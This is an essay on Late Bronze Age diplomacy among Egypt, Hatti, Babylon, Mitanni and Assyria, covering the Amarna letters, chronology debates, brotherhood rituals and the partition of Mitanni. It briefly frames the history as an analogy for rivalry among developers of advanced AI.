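# The Late Bronze Age great powers: why their order collapsed instead of passing to one ruler, and what that suggests about rival AI powers

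## The five kingdoms and how we know about them

Between about 1500 and 1200 BCE, late in the Bronze Age, five kingdoms dominated the lands between the Nile, central Turkey and the Persian Gulf: Egypt, Hatti (the kingdom of the Hittites), Babylon, Mitanni and Assyria. Their rulers fought over the small states between them, but they also wrote to one another as "brothers", exchanged gifts and arranged marriages between their families. None ever ruled all the others. Around 1200 BCE Hatti disappeared, along with many smaller kingdoms and much of the region's long-distance trade and diplomacy.

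### The map

Egypt lay along the Nile and also held Nubia, the gold-producing region to the south. Hatti occupied the central Anatolian plateau, in modern Turkey, with its capital at Hattusa. Babylon, under a Kassite dynasty, ruled what is now southern Iraq. *Late Bronze Age Internationalism*, a handout from ISAC, the University of Chicago's institute for ancient cultures, places Mitanni in north-eastern Syria, south-eastern Turkey and northern Iraq. Archaeologists are still unsure where its capital, Washukanni, stood. Assyria began as the land around a single city, Ashur, on the Tigris.

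Syria and Palestine lay in the middle, within reach of Egypt from the south, Hatti from the north and Mitanni from the east. The political scientist David Wilkinson, in *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC* (2004), calls this strip the "crucial cockpit" of the system. Wars over towns like Qadesh and Aleppo showed how strong Egypt was against Mitanni or Hatti, which a war in Nubia could not, and these towns changed hands repeatedly. Elam in south-western Iran, Arzawa in western Anatolia and the island of Cyprus also took part, at the edges of the system. Wilkinson assigns Greece to a separate Aegean system.

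The five kingdoms were never equals for long. Egypt counted as a great power for nearly the whole period. Hatti went through a century of usurpations after about 1500 and lost much territory to invaders after 1390. Its kings rebuilt it in the middle of the fourteenth century. Babylon was rich and well fortified and seldom tried to expand. Mitanni was Egypt's main rival in the fifteenth century and later its ally, until the Hittite king Suppiluliuma I broke its power in the 1330s.

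Assyria spent most of this time as a minor vassal of Mitanni, and Babylon claimed it too. The Assyrian ruler Ashur-uballit I began to call himself "king" instead of "governor", perhaps in the 1350s. Once Mitanni had collapsed, he wrote to Egypt as a Great King and an equal, and Assyria took over part of Mitanni's land. So the usual list of five kingdoms includes both Mitanni, which was in decline, and Assyria, the former vassal that replaced it.

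### Great Kings, vassals and palaces

A Great King was a ruler whom other leading rulers accepted as their equal and who had kings of his own beneath him. Their acceptance mattered as much as his military strength. When Ashur-uballit claimed the rank, the king of Babylon, Burnaburiash II, protested that the Assyrians should have become his vassals when Mitanni lost its hold on them. The rank could also outlast the power behind it. In a treaty from the early thirteenth century, Muwatalli II of Hatti recognised Egypt, Babylon and Assyria as his equals. He also included Mitanni, "curiously" in Wilkinson's word, decades after its defeat. This recognised equality is called brotherhood, and the kings expressed it in letters, gifts and marriages.

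A vassal was a lesser king who had sworn an oath to a Great King and owed him tribute, troops and loyalty. He kept his throne and ran his own town, but could not conduct foreign policy against his master. The treaty that Mursili II of Hatti imposed on Tuppi-Teshub of Amurru, a small state in southern Syria, forbade him to contact Egypt secretly or defect to it. Some historians prefer the word "client". An essay on a Harvard University course site uses it for Egypt's subject kings in the Levant (the eastern Mediterranean coast and its hinterland). It argues that the pharaoh kept control there with few resources because he let these kings compete to prove their loyalty and did not manage their quarrels.

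Each Great King relied on a palace economy, in which a royal centre collects, stores and redistributes much of what people produce and trade. According to Wilkinson, Egypt under Thutmose III received about 660 pounds of Nubian gold a year, which paid for its influence abroad. A royal gift therefore also moved goods between two treasuries, and it's often hard to separate diplomacy from trade.

### Three archives

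Most of what historians know about these dealings comes from clay tablets in cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of Mesopotamia. The courts wrote to one another mainly in Akkadian, the language of Babylon and Assyria. Even the pharaoh's vassals in the Levant used it to write to Egypt.

The most famous tablets come from Tell el-Amarna, the site of a short-lived capital that the pharaoh Akhenaten built. Local people found most of them in 1887. Accounts of the discovery conflict, with some crediting a peasant woman and others a group of farmers, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Amarna Letters* (2016). Villagers later pointed archaeologists to a building whose bricks were stamped "The Place of the Correspondence of Pharaoh".

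Counts of the Amarna tablets differ. Oracc's *The Amarna Letters* (2014), part of an online library of cuneiform texts, lists 346 letters, four administrative lists and 28 scholarly and literary texts that were probably used to train scribes. USC Dornsife's *Where is Amarna?* counts 382 tablets, 350 of them letters. Only a small part of the collection is correspondence between Great Kings. Oracc assigns 305 texts to Egypt's correspondence with its vassals, which leaves about forty letters for everyone else. Nearly all the letters date from the reigns of Amenhotep III and his son Akhenaten, so they cover only a few decades out of three centuries.

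The collection is also one-sided, because it consists mostly of letters Egypt received. Most of the letters the pharaoh sent to other courts are lost, though the few found at Amarna include two replies to a king of Babylon. Historians can read at length what foreign kings thought of Egypt's gifts, but they mostly have to guess what Egypt answered. The evidence for Mitanni is worse. Excavators have found no royal annals or chronicles at its sites, and its history comes largely from its neighbours, two of which divided up its territory.

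Tablets from Hattusa, the Hittite capital, fill some of these gaps. They include treaties, royal prayers, edicts to vassals, and kings' year-by-year annals of their campaigns. They also include thirteenth-century letters from Ramesses II of Egypt to the Hittite king Hattusili III and his queen Puduhepa, which are useful because few of the Amarna letters were sent from Egypt.

Even when both kingdoms' copies of a document survive, they can differ. The Egyptian hieroglyphic version of the peace treaty between Ramesses and Hattusili, translated from the text Hattusili sent, refers to earlier agreements between the two kingdoms. The cuneiform version from Hattusa has no such passage. Devecchi and Miller (2011), in *Hittite-Egyptian Synchronisms and their Consequences for Ancient Near Eastern Chronology*, complain that specialists in Hittite history have tended to read only the cuneiform text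 and so have missed the evidence for two older treaties.

The third archive comes from Ugarit, a trading port on the Syrian coast that was in Egypt's sphere and later in Hatti's, and it gives a vassal's view. Finds there include a letter from Egypt from the time of the pharaoh Merneptah, another that probably came from an Assyrian king, and stone vessels bearing pharaohs' names. Since a vassal was forbidden to deal with his master's enemies, Devecchi and Miller read the Egyptian objects at Ugarit as a sign that Egypt and Hatti were then at peace. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that vassals obeyed the rule.

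All this evidence is slanted, and the fullest accounts of wars come from what Wilkinson calls "boastful victors and conquerors". Gaps in the records are even harder to interpret, because a kingdom that stops producing records may have fallen apart or may only have stayed within its borders. Wilkinson treats a short gap as a quiet period and a very long one, such as a 300-year gap in Elam, as a real loss of state power. This rule is a convention, and any study of collapse depends heavily on it.

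### Why the dates disagree

Scribes dated events by the regnal year of their own king, so the kingdoms shared no common starting point. Historians put each kingdom's reigns in order, then link the lists wherever two kings had dealings. For instance, Kadashman-Enlil I of Babylon scolded Amenhotep III for not telling him about a great festival, probably one of the jubilees that the pharaoh held from his 30th year on. Kadashman-Enlil's son Burnaburiash II then wrote to the same pharaoh, who died in his 37th or 38th year. Burnaburiash must therefore have come to the throne in the few years between the festival and the pharaoh's death, a period that Devecchi and Miller put at about 1359 to 1353.

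That last step, into years BCE, needs at least one reign with a fixed date. For this period, scholars fix that date using a few Egyptian observations of the moon, but these fit more than one year because lunar patterns repeat. The low chronology, which many Egyptologists follow, dates the start of Thutmose III's reign to 1479 and Ramesses II's to 1279.

Scholars long thought that the pharaoh Horemheb, who ruled between those two dates, reigned for 27 or 28 years. Jacobus van Dijk's 2008 work reduced the estimate to about 14. The missing years must now be assigned to another king, unless one of the two dates is revised.

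Wilkinson counts at least nine competing Egyptian chronologies. He dates Thutmose IV's reign to 1400–1390, while ISAC dates it to 1425–1417. Proposed dates for Ahmose, who founded the dynasty, range from 1580–1557 to 1524–1499.

Radiocarbon now offers an independent check. Bruins and van der Plicht (2025), in *The Minoan Thera eruption predates Pharaoh Ahmose*, dated straw from a mudbrick stamped with Ahmose's throne name, a linen burial cloth and a set of wooden funerary figures. Their results favour a low (later) chronology for the start of his dynasty. The sample is small, but the most obvious source of error, old plant matter in the Nile mud, would make the brick look too early, so it would not explain the late date.

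Scholars once disagreed even more about earlier Mesopotamian dates. Their estimates for the Hittite sack of Babylon, which allowed the Kassites to take power there, range from 1651 to 1499 BC. *Radiocarbon offsets and old world chronology* (2020) reports that tree rings and radiocarbon from two Anatolian palaces fit only the chronologies that date the sack to 1595 or 1587.

Moving a date by a few years can change which rulers dealt with each other. A pharaoh's widow once asked Suppiluliuma I for one of his sons to marry. Wilkinson takes her for Tutankhamun's widow. Devecchi and Miller rule Tutankhamun out and favour Akhenaten as the dead king, because of a broken tablet in which Suppiluliuma's son Mursili II trades angry letters with an Egyptian called Ar-ma-a. The argument depends on Ar-ma-a being Horemheb, and on his still being a general in Mursili's ninth year. If both are true, the roughly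 four years between Tutankhamun's death and Horemheb's accession are too few for the end of Suppiluliuma's reign and nine years of Mursili's. Both are open to doubt. Simon has shown that a cuneiform scribe should have written Horemheb's name with an initial *h*, which weakens the identification with Ar-ma-a.

From here on, the dates are Wilkinson's where he gives them, because his scheme covers all five kingdoms and agrees with the low chronology on Ramesses II. He admits that it fits Babylon worst, so the Babylonian dates come from Devecchi and Miller. Any single date could be off by a decade or more, but the order of events is much more certain.

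| Kingdom | Heartland | When it was a great power | Key kings (all dates BCE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Nile valley | Nearly throughout | Thutmose III (from 1479; sole ruler 1458–1426), Amenhotep III (1390–1352), Akhenaten (1352–1338), Ramesses II (1279–1213) |
| Hatti | Central Anatolia | On and off until c. 1350, then until c. 1200 | Suppiluliuma I (c. 1344–1322), Mursili II (1321–1295), Muwatalli II (c. 1295–1272), Hattusili III (mid-13th century) |
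| Babylon | Southern Iraq | For most of the period, seldom expanding | Burnaburiash II (from c. 1359–1353), Kadashman-Enlil II (1263–1255) |
| Mitanni | Northern Mesopotamia | c. 1500 to the 1330s | Parattarna (c. 1465), Saushtatar (c. 1420), Tushratta (by 1354, died c. 1327) |
| Assyria | Upper Tigris | From the 1330s | Ashur-uballit I (c. 1362–1327), Adad-nirari I (1307–1275), Tukulti-Ninurta I (late 13th century) |

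### Persist, consolidate or collapse

Polarity means the number of great powers in a system of states and how unequal they are. Wilkinson gives it seven possible values. In an empire, one centralised state controls the vast majority of the territory and people. Under hegemony, one power leads and the others govern themselves but defer to it. A system is unipolar without hegemony when it has a single superpower that the rest resist or ignore. A system with two great powers is bipolar, one with three is tripolar, and one with more than three is multipolar. A nonpolar system has many small states and no great power.

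He then codes the system at ten-year intervals. Of the 23 snapshots from 1500 to 1280, ten are multipolar, five bipolar, five unipolar and three hegemonic. Only the 1330 snapshot has all five kingdoms on the list, along with Elam, and by then Mitanni had already lost most of Syria.

In all three snapshots classed as hegemonic, from 1380 to 1360, Egypt is the hegemon. This classification is debatable because Wilkinson's test for hegemony requires other states, especially former great powers, to pay tribute or otherwise submit, and the Great Kings who wrote to Amenhotep III late in his reign addressed him as an equal. Egypt arguably came close to leading the other powers for a generation.

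Consolidation is the change from several great powers to one hegemon or empire. Collapse is a rapid loss of central government, population centres and long-distance exchange. It differs from conquest by a rival, as when Mitanni fell to its neighbours, who took over its land and vassals. When Hatti fell around 1200, no other Great King took its place in Anatolia.

Several great powers side by side may persist, with members rising and dropping out, or they may pass to one ruler, or they may fall together. The same three outcomes are open to any set of rivals, including the states and companies now competing to build advanced AI. Theories of world history mostly concern the first two. Under some of the hypotheses that Wilkinson sets out to test, the system drifts towards universal empire; under others, it alternates endlessly or keeps a lasting balance. Collapse comes up only as something that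 might follow an empire. His coding of the system continues to 700 BCE, and in none of its 81 snapshots was the system either a single empire or entirely without great powers.

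## How the kings wrote to one another as brothers

Brotherhood between Great Kings followed a routine. One king sent a messenger with a greeting and a gift. The other received the messenger, entertained him and sent him home with a gift in return. From time to time, the two courts negotiated a marriage. When a step went wrong, the offended king complained in writing, usually at length, and historians can learn from these complaints what he thought the other side owed him.

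### How many letters there are

The archaeologist Eric Cline counts 349 letters among the 382 Amarna tablets, according to a review of his book *Love, War, and Diplomacy* in the magazine *Ancient Egypt* (2026). In *The Amarna Letters* (1992), long the usual English translation, William Moran counts 350 letters and inventories together, or 345 letters without the five inventories. Nobody knows how many more tablets were lost. Cline's reviewer says nearly half broke on a donkey's back on the way to Luxor and Cairo, but Moran traces the usual estimate of 150 to 200 lost tablets to reports of doubtful accuracy.

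Scholars number the tablets with the prefix EA, for El-Amarna, and the first 44 cover the foreign courts that dealt with Egypt more or less as equals. Aissaoui (2018), in *The Amarna diplomacy in IR perspective*, refers to "some forty" letters to or from Great Kings, which is roughly the size of that whole group. But ten of the 44 concern Cyprus and Arzawa, several others are dowry lists or letters from members of a royal family, and only 25 are letters from one Great King to another.

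| Court corresponding with Egypt | Tablets | King to king | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | EA 1–14 | 11 | A princess's letter, two inventories |
| Assyria | EA 15–16 | 2 | None |
| Mitanni | EA 17–30 | 9 | A letter to the Egyptian queen Tiye, a travel pass, two inventories, one fragment |
| Hatti | EA 41–44 | 3 | A prince's letter |

The two letters from the pharaoh are exceptions. Moran suspects that Egyptian scribes usually drafted such letters in Egyptian, sent a translation and filed the original in another office, whose contents are lost. So general claims about royal diplomacy in this period rest on about two dozen letters, nearly all from people who wanted something from the pharaoh.

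Cline mapped the archive as a network of the 246 kings and vassals named in the letters and the 464 connections between them, fewer than four per ruler on average. Egyptian kings dominated only two of the ten clusters he found, which is surprising for letters dug up in Egypt. Akhenaten and Burnaburiash II of Babylon had more contacts in common with each other than with anyone else, and the reviewer takes this as a sign that Akhenaten cared more about foreign affairs than historians used to believe. That inference is weaker, because Burnaburiash wrote about a quarter of the surviving letters between Great Kings and freely mentioned people by name, so any map drawn from this archive would probably put him close to the pharaoh.

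### The greeting

A letter opened with an instruction to the scribe who would read it aloud. It began with "Say to" and the recipient's name, followed by "thus" and the sender's name. The sender then reported that all was well with him and wished the same for his brother and his brother's wives, sons, magnates, horses and chariots. The report on himself was optional, and the Assyrian king left it out, but every sender included the good wishes.

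Even the order of the names in a letter could cause trouble. Most kings followed an old Babylonian form that put the recipient first and did not indicate rank. The Egyptian and Hittite courts also knew another form, in which a superior or an equal put his own name first. Suppiluliuma I of Hatti puts his name first in EA 41, where he asks a new pharaoh why he has held back the presents his father used to send. In EA 42 a Hittite king protests that the pharaoh has placed his own name above the Hittite king's on a tablet, and asks who is now spoiling their good relations.

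After the names, allied kings wrote as family. They called each other brothers, spoke of belonging to one household and said they "loved" each other. "This is your house," Ashur-uballit I of Assyria tells the pharaoh, inviting him to send for whatever he needs. The word "love" alone did not make two rulers equals, since vassals and their masters also used it, but "brother" did. That term had little to do with actual kinship. In EA 19, Tushratta of Mitanni addresses Amenhotep III as both his brother and his son-in-law, which *The Amarna Letters and the Scribes Who Wrote Them*, a companion to the texts, gives as proof that the term was symbolic.

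### Messengers

A host king was expected to give foreign envoys a place at his table, lodging, food and presents. In EA 7, Burnaburiash, the king of Babylon, explains that he has been ill, and that this is why the pharaoh's envoy has never eaten or drunk with him. He then says he grew angry because his brother the pharaoh had sent nobody to ask after his health. The Egyptian envoy told him that Egypt was too far away for the pharaoh to have heard. Burnaburiash asked his own envoy, who agreed about the distance, and he stopped being angry. He may not have known how far away Egypt was, or he may have staged the whole exchange so that he could complain and forgive in the same letter.

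An envoy could leave only when his host let him go, which could take years. Kadashman-Enlil I of Babylon writes in EA 3 that Amenhotep III has kept his messenger for six years. Burnaburiash complains of a two-year delay. Ashur-uballit of Assyria asks why his men must stand out in the sun until they die, and adds that if the king profits from it, by all means let them die there. The Egyptologist Donald Redford connects this with Akhenaten's habit of holding audiences outdoors as part of his sun worship. Moran thinks Ashur-uballit more likely meant the desert road.

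The British historian Herbert Butterfield had such delays in mind when he found no trace of "the diplomatic craft" in the letters, only "straight bleating or begging" (quoted in Aissaoui). But detaining envoys could be useful. In EA 28, Tushratta complains that Akhenaten is holding two of his envoys, and announces that he will keep the Egyptian envoy Mane until they come home. The kings had no higher court to appeal to. A king could hurt another by holding his messenger, with little harm to himself, and either king could end the quarrel by letting a man go.

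Burnaburiash also held the pharaoh responsible for attacks on Babylonians travelling through lands under Egyptian control. In EA 7 he reports that two of the pharaoh's subordinates, one of them a governor, each robbed a caravan belonging to his envoy Salmu. He asks his brother to judge the case and make good the loss. In EA 8 he complains that two local rulers in Canaan, the southern part of the Levant, sent men to kill a party of Babylonian merchants and take their money. He tells the pharaoh that "Canaan is your country" and that its kings are the pharaoh's servants, so the pharaoh owes compensation and must put the killers to death. He warns that if they live they will kill again, perhaps the pharaoh's own messengers, and the two courts will lose touch. In case the culprits deny it, he points to two survivors whom they are still holding and whom the pharaoh can question.

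He does more than complain. He applies the rule that an overlord answers to his brother for the crimes of his vassals, and he supports his case with evidence and an appeal to the pharaoh's own interest. We don't know whether anybody paid.

### Gifts and gold

A letter normally came with a "greeting-gift" and asked for one in return. Burnaburiash writes in EA 9 that ever since their ancestors declared their friendship, the two houses have sent each other beautiful presents and refused no request for anything beautiful. In theory neither king needed the gifts. In EA 10 he calls himself a man "for whom nothing is scarce" and says the same of the pharaoh. Moran reads this as a statement of independence. Gifts between brothers were supposed to express friendship, and a king who needed the goods would be trading for them instead.

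And then they ask for gold. Babylonian kings wanted it for building projects, and they wanted it on time. The Babylonian king who wrote EA 4, probably Kadashman-Enlil, demands his by the month of Tammuz or Ab, in high summer. If it comes, he will give the pharaoh a daughter. If it comes too late for the work, he will send it back, even if it amounts to 3,000 talents, and the pharaoh will get no bride. (A talent was 60 minas, and a mina about half a kilogram, so he is turning down roughly a hundred tons of imaginary gold.)

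The kings also checked what they received. Kadashman-Enlil waited six years for 30 minas of gold, then complained about its colour. Burnaburiash put 20 minas into a kiln and got back less than five, which he said looked like ashes when they cooled. Egyptian gold was greyish because it naturally contained a lot of silver. That may explain the colour, but hardly the loss of three quarters of the weight. Burnaburiash tactfully suggested to the pharaoh that some deputy must have sealed the shipment, and that in future his brother should check the gold in person.

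Tushratta was the most persistent of them. In EA 19 he remarks that gold in his brother's country "is as plentiful as dirt" and asks for very large quantities of it, unworked. He wants it for his grandfather's mausoleum and as a bride-price for his daughter, and he offers ten times whatever the pharaoh may ask of him. In EA 20 he describes opening a shipment in front of his foreign guests, who wept and asked whether it was really gold. They told him that a friend would not send such things to a man he loved. After Amenhotep III died, Tushratta wrote to Akhenaten in EA 27 that the old king had promised him statues of solid gold and that his own envoys had seen them in Egypt, but Akhenaten had sent wooden ones plated with gold.

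According to Moran, the kings' ordinary gifts to one another often had more symbolic than economic value, but he calls the value of the gifts that went with a marriage "staggering". Burnaburiash's presents were mostly between one and four minas of lapis lazuli (a blue stone from the east), sometimes with a few teams of horses. By contrast, an Egyptian list of marriage gifts to Babylon, EA 14, records more than half a ton of gold.

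### Daughters

The kings were not equals in marriage. Pharaohs married the daughters of other Great Kings but gave none of their own. In EA 4, the Babylonian king, who had asked for an Egyptian princess, quoted the pharaoh's reply that from time immemorial "no daughter of the king of Egypt is given to anyone". He argued that the pharaoh was a king and could do as he pleased, and asked who would object if he gave one. When that failed, he suggested that the pharaoh send any beautiful woman "as if she were" his daughter, since nobody would know. *The El-Amarna Correspondence* (Rainey 2015), a newer edition based on a fresh inspection of all the surviving tablets, has different wording in places but the same request.

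He apparently cared less about who the woman's parents were than about what other people would believe, but even this lesser request failed. He still maintained relations, and in the same letter he offered his own daughter in exchange for gold delivered in the summer.

A princess's family might lose track of her once she reached Egypt. The father of Kadashman-Enlil of Babylon had given Amenhotep III a daughter. When Kadashman-Enlil asked after her, his envoys could not tell whether the woman the Egyptians showed them was his sister or some poor man's child. In his reply, EA 1, the pharaoh asks why Kadashman-Enlil had sent nobodies, one of them an ass-herder, instead of a dignitary who knew her. Kadashman-Enlil had also remarked that other kings gave his envoys presents when they visited his daughters. The pharaoh answers that it is a fine thing to give away daughters to get "a nugget of gold"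 from the neighbours. He adds that he has stopped giving the Babylonian envoys presents because they lie about him at home whatever he does.

In EA 11, Burnaburiash worried that the escort taking his daughter to Egypt was too small. Egyptian envoys had already sealed the betrothal by pouring oil on her head, but the official who came to fetch her had brought only five chariots. Burnaburiash imagined the neighbouring kings talking about a Great King's daughter who travelled with five chariots, and recalled an earlier princess who had gone to Egypt with 3,000 soldiers. He wanted more chariots and men. Later in the letter he turns to Egyptian gold, and says he would like the neighbours to hear that it is plentiful and that there are "brotherhood, amity, peace" between the kings.

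Tushratta's daughter Tadu-Heba took a fortune with her to Egypt. The inventory of her wedding gifts, EA 22, opens with four fast horses and a chariot covered in 320 shekels of gold. It also lists iron-bladed daggers, shoes with gold ornaments, scented oils, blankets and thousands of arrows. *Marriage Diplomacy*, an essay from a Harvard course, concludes that such marriages strengthened the idea that all the Great Kings belonged to one community. They did, but the king of Egypt took brides without sending his own daughters abroad, and the other kings put up with it. Özbilen (2024), in *Pentarşik Diplomasinin Geç Tunç Çağı Akdeniz Havzası'ndaki Örneği*, a Turkish study of the Amarna age as a club of five powers, says bluntly that the other kings sent daughters to the Egyptian harem and demanded plenty of gold in return.

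### How Assyria got in

Özbilen adds that a king had to earn the right to call another king "my brother". Assyria is the only case in which historians can trace how a king earned it.

Ashur-uballit's first letter, EA 15, is cautious and does not call the pharaoh brother. In Rainey's translation, which Aissaoui quotes, he explains that his fathers have not written before and that he is writing today. He sends a fine chariot, two horses and a date-stone of lapis lazuli. In return he asks only that his envoy may see the pharaoh and his country and then leave without delay. He seems to be finding out whether Egypt will receive an Assyrian.

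Egypt evidently did, because by EA 16 Egyptian envoys have been to see him, and he now calls himself a "Great King" and the pharaoh's brother. He is building a palace, and he asks why the pharaoh is so sparing with gold when "gold in your country is dirt" that people simply pick up. He asks whether the present he has received is fit for a Great King, and complains that it does not even cover his messengers' travel costs. He says he is the equal of the king of Hanigalbat (another name for Mitanni), to whom the pharaoh's father had sent 20 talents of gold. Scholars have had to restore the word "equal" from a gap in the tablet, but the title "Great King" in the opening line leaves little doubt that he was claiming equal rank.

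In support, Ashur-uballit says that his ancestor Ashur-nadin-ahhe also received 20 talents of gold when he wrote to Egypt. But in EA 15 he had said that his fathers never wrote. The two statements can hardly both be true, though each suited its purpose. In EA 15 he was a newcomer being modest about his family, but now he was demanding gold, and it helped to have an ancestor who had received some. The amount is also suspicious. It comes to more than half a ton, so much that Moran thinks it may have been a marriage payment. If so, Ashur-uballit was comparing an ordinary greeting-gift with a payment for a bride.

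In EA 9, Burnaburiash of Babylon objects to Egypt receiving the Assyrians. He begins by reminding the pharaoh of a favour. When the Canaanites invited his ancestor Kurigalzu to join a revolt against Egypt, Kurigalzu refused and threatened to plunder them if they became the pharaoh's enemies. Burnaburiash now wants the favour returned. He says that the Assyrians are his vassals, that he did not send them, and that they have no right to be at the Egyptian court. He asks the pharaoh, "if you love me," to do no business with them and to send them back empty-handed.

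He may have written this before EA 16, although accounts of the affair often assume he wrote it afterwards. Aissaoui takes Akhenaten to be the pharaoh in both letters. Moran prefers Tutankhamun for EA 9, and notes that the damaged name in EA 16 may be that of Ay, Tutankhamun's successor. If the pharaohs are Tutankhamun and Ay, the protest came first, and Egypt kept sending envoys and gold to Assyria despite it.

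Burnaburiash failed to keep Assyria from being treated as an equal. Aissaoui concludes that Egypt recognised Assyria as a great power, perhaps as a counterweight to Hatti, though he admits that the evidence for the motive is circumstantial. The evidence for recognition is also indirect, because no letter survives in which a pharaoh calls Ashur-uballit his brother. We know only of the envoys and a gift that Ashur-uballit thought too small. Burnaburiash eventually agreed to a marriage between his family and Ashur-uballit's. There seems to have been no procedure for admitting a new Great King, and nobody seems to have had the power to veto one. Assyria's king became one because enough of the others began to treat him as one once Mitanni could no longer hold him down.

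### What brotherhood was for

The historian Mario Liverani points out in *Prestige and Interest* (1990) that each king had two audiences. To other courts he described the gifts as an exchange between equals, but to his own subjects he could present the same goods as tribute from distant lands. In EA 1 the pharaoh answers a complaint from Kadashman-Enlil, whose chariots had been put with those of the "mayors", the Egyptian court's word for its vassals in the Levant. Kadashman-Enlil said this humiliated him in front of the whole country, since anyone watching would have taken Babylon for another vassal, but the pharaoh dismissed the complaint. Tushratta also cared how he looked at home, and in EA 20 he asks his brother the pharaoh to glorify him "before my country and before my foreign guests". On this reading, brotherhood let kings who each claimed at home to have no equal deal with one another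 without giving up that claim.

In 1996 Raymond Cohen, a scholar of international relations, and Raymond Westbrook, a historian of ancient law, brought historians of the ancient Near East together with social scientists and two working diplomats. The papers appeared as *Amarna Diplomacy* (2000). The editors conclude that the Great Kings had a working diplomatic system, which led them mostly to negotiate instead of fight. Not all their contributors were as sure. Rodolfo Ragionieri called it an international society "in the making". Aissaoui counts Geoffrey Berridge among the scholars who treat the lack of resident ambassadors as a sign of crudeness, and thinks these scholars exaggerate its importance.

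Geography weakens the editors' conclusion. Egypt and Babylon, whose letters make up nearly half of those between Great Kings, shared no border. They were a long march apart and had little to fight over, so they would probably have stayed at peace even without exchanging gifts.

In the same volume, the political scientist Steven David gives the realist reading in *Realism, Constructivism, and the Amarna Letters* (2000). Realists hold that states with no authority above them look first to their own power and safety, whatever their rulers say to one another. Much in the letters supports this view. Assyria's rank followed its strength, and appeals to love did not keep its envoys out of Egypt. Egypt could refuse to give daughters in marriage because it had the gold. Tushratta wrote more warmly about brotherhood than anyone, but this did not save his kingdom from Suppiluliuma. If kings with quite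 different gods and customs behaved like this 3,300 years ago, realism seems to describe something permanent about how states behave.

Constructivists answer that what a ruler wants depends on shared ideas about what he is. Ashur-uballit already had his land and his army when he wrote EA 16. He wanted Egypt to treat him as a Great King, which he could want only if Great Kings were a recognised group with known manners. Burnaburiash's five chariots are a similar case, because a larger escort would not have made Babylon any safer. A realist can reply that reputation is a form of power, since a king whom others see humiliated invites attack. That is fair, but it concedes much of the constructivist case, because chariots and forms of address can affect a king's safety only if other kings agree on what they mean.

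Aissaoui is closer to the realists. In the letters he finds the standard themes of international politics, including states that try to offset one another's power with no ruler above them, though he thinks this world was less brutal than classical Greece. In his dissertation, *A Regional International System or an International Society of States?*, Aissaoui (2026) uses a distinction from the English School, a group of theorists who study order among states. States form an international system when each has to reckon with what the others do, and an international society when they also accept common rules and institutions. He is confident that the Near East had a system, but says a similarly developed society is much harder to demonstrate, though he does not rule out elements of one.

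### Ritual or restraint

In much of this debate, both sides can explain the same letters. Brotherhood might have been only ritual, a polite style that did not change how the kings acted. Or it might have restrained them, so that a king gave up something he wanted because a brother was involved. Evidence of a king making such a sacrifice would help. More examples of polite language would not settle the matter, because both sides can already account for them.

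Kurigalzu's refusal to help the Canaanites is the best candidate in the archive for a case where brotherhood restrained a king. He passed up a chance to weaken Egypt, and Burnaburiash says that he did so for the sake of the pharaoh's ancestor. But Burnaburiash tells the story a generation or more later, in a letter that asks for gold and a diplomatic favour, and Ashur-uballit's two versions of his family history show that a king's account of his ancestors can't be taken on trust. Kurigalzu may also have had little to gain from helping, since Canaan was a long way from Babylon. A letter from Kurigalzu himself, or from one of the Canaanite towns, would be better evidence than the kings' declarations of love, however many there are.

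The murdered merchants offer a cleaner test. If Egyptian records showed that the pharaoh punished his own vassals and compensated Babylon, while merchants from countries outside the brotherhood got nothing for the same crime, then the brotherhood made a difference that the general value of trade could not explain. If all merchants were treated the same, the rule that Burnaburiash appealed to was only good business. The answer may have been in the Egyptian-language files that Moran thinks are lost.

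Muwatalli II's treaty still honoured Mitanni as an equal after its defeat, which also suggests that a king's rank did not simply reflect his power. But Muwatalli gave up nothing by extending this courtesy, so we can infer little about what he would have given up for it.

Brotherhood was tested hardest between kings who shared a frontier and competed for the states along it, as the kings of Egypt and Hatti did. In the letter EA 41, the Hittite king Suppiluliuma assures the new pharaoh that he never refused the pharaoh's father anything, and asks for gold and silver statues and a large piece of lapis lazuli. During the same decades he was making friends among Egypt's vassals in Syria, and the ruler of Amurru, a buffer state between the two empires, permanently switched his allegiance to him.

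## How the kings checked one another and why none ruled the rest

Aziru, the ruler of Amurru, changed sides because Hatti was winning. In the 1330s Suppiluliuma I broke Mitanni and took over its vassals in Syria, and over the next century his successors fought Egypt and then Assyria to keep what he had gained. Mitanni's fate shows that one Great King could end another's power for good. Other kings tried to do the same, but it happened only once among the five kingdoms.

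### The partition of Mitanni

Suppiluliuma gave his own account of the war in a treaty with Shattiwaza, a son of the Mitannian king Tushratta. Luckenbill (1921) translated the treaty in *Hittite Treaties and Letters*, spelling the prince's name "Mattiuaza".

Before attacking, Suppiluliuma made a treaty with Artatama, a rival of Tushratta who called himself king of the Hurrians, the people of Mitanni. Hittite troops then began to plunder Mitannian land near the Euphrates. Tushratta warned that if they went on, he would cross the river and plunder Hittite land in return. The threat might have deterred a more cautious king, but Suppiluliuma called it presumptuous and gave it as his reason for invading.

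He first crossed the upper Euphrates into Ishuwa, where peoples who had rebelled against his father had taken refuge, and brought them back under Hittite rule. Next he stormed the fortress of Kutmar and gave it to the ruler of Alshe, a small kingdom north of Mitanni. With Alshe on his side, he entered Mitanni's heartland. By his account, Tushratta marched out to meet him but never fought. Suppiluliuma then recrossed the Euphrates and seized Aleppo and several other Syrian kingdoms, all within one year. He says he did not intend to attack Qadesh (often spelled Kadesh), but its ruler came out to fight him, so he carried the ruler and his son off to Hatti. Qadesh was Egypt's vassal, so the war against Mitanni had become a war against Egypt too.

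Tushratta survived the invasion, but one of his sons then killed him. "All of Mitanni went to ruin," in Luckenbill's translation, and the Assyrians and the people of Alshe divided it between them. Suppiluliuma insists that until then he had not crossed the river or carried off anything from Mitanni, but earlier in the same treaty he describes crossing the river and driving home the oxen, sheep and horses of a Mitannian fortress.

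Shattiwaza had escaped an attempt on his life and fled to Hatti. After the conquest, Suppiluliuma gave him a daughter in marriage and sent him back across the Euphrates with a Hittite prince, Piyassili, to take his father's throne. The terms allowed Shattiwaza ten other women, but none could rank above his Hittite wife, and her descendants would inherit the kingdom. Piyassili, who became viceroy at Carchemish, received a row of fortresses along the Euphrates, and Shattiwaza had to promise not to seize any riverside town beyond those he already held.

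Suppiluliuma says he acted so that a great country might not perish, and boasts that he brought "the dead Mitanni" back to life. He probably did it to protect Hatti from Assyria. Mitanni had stood between Hatti and Assyria, and once it was gone Hatti had a new and ambitious neighbour. A weak Mitanni that owed its existence to Hatti could keep the Assyrians at a distance.

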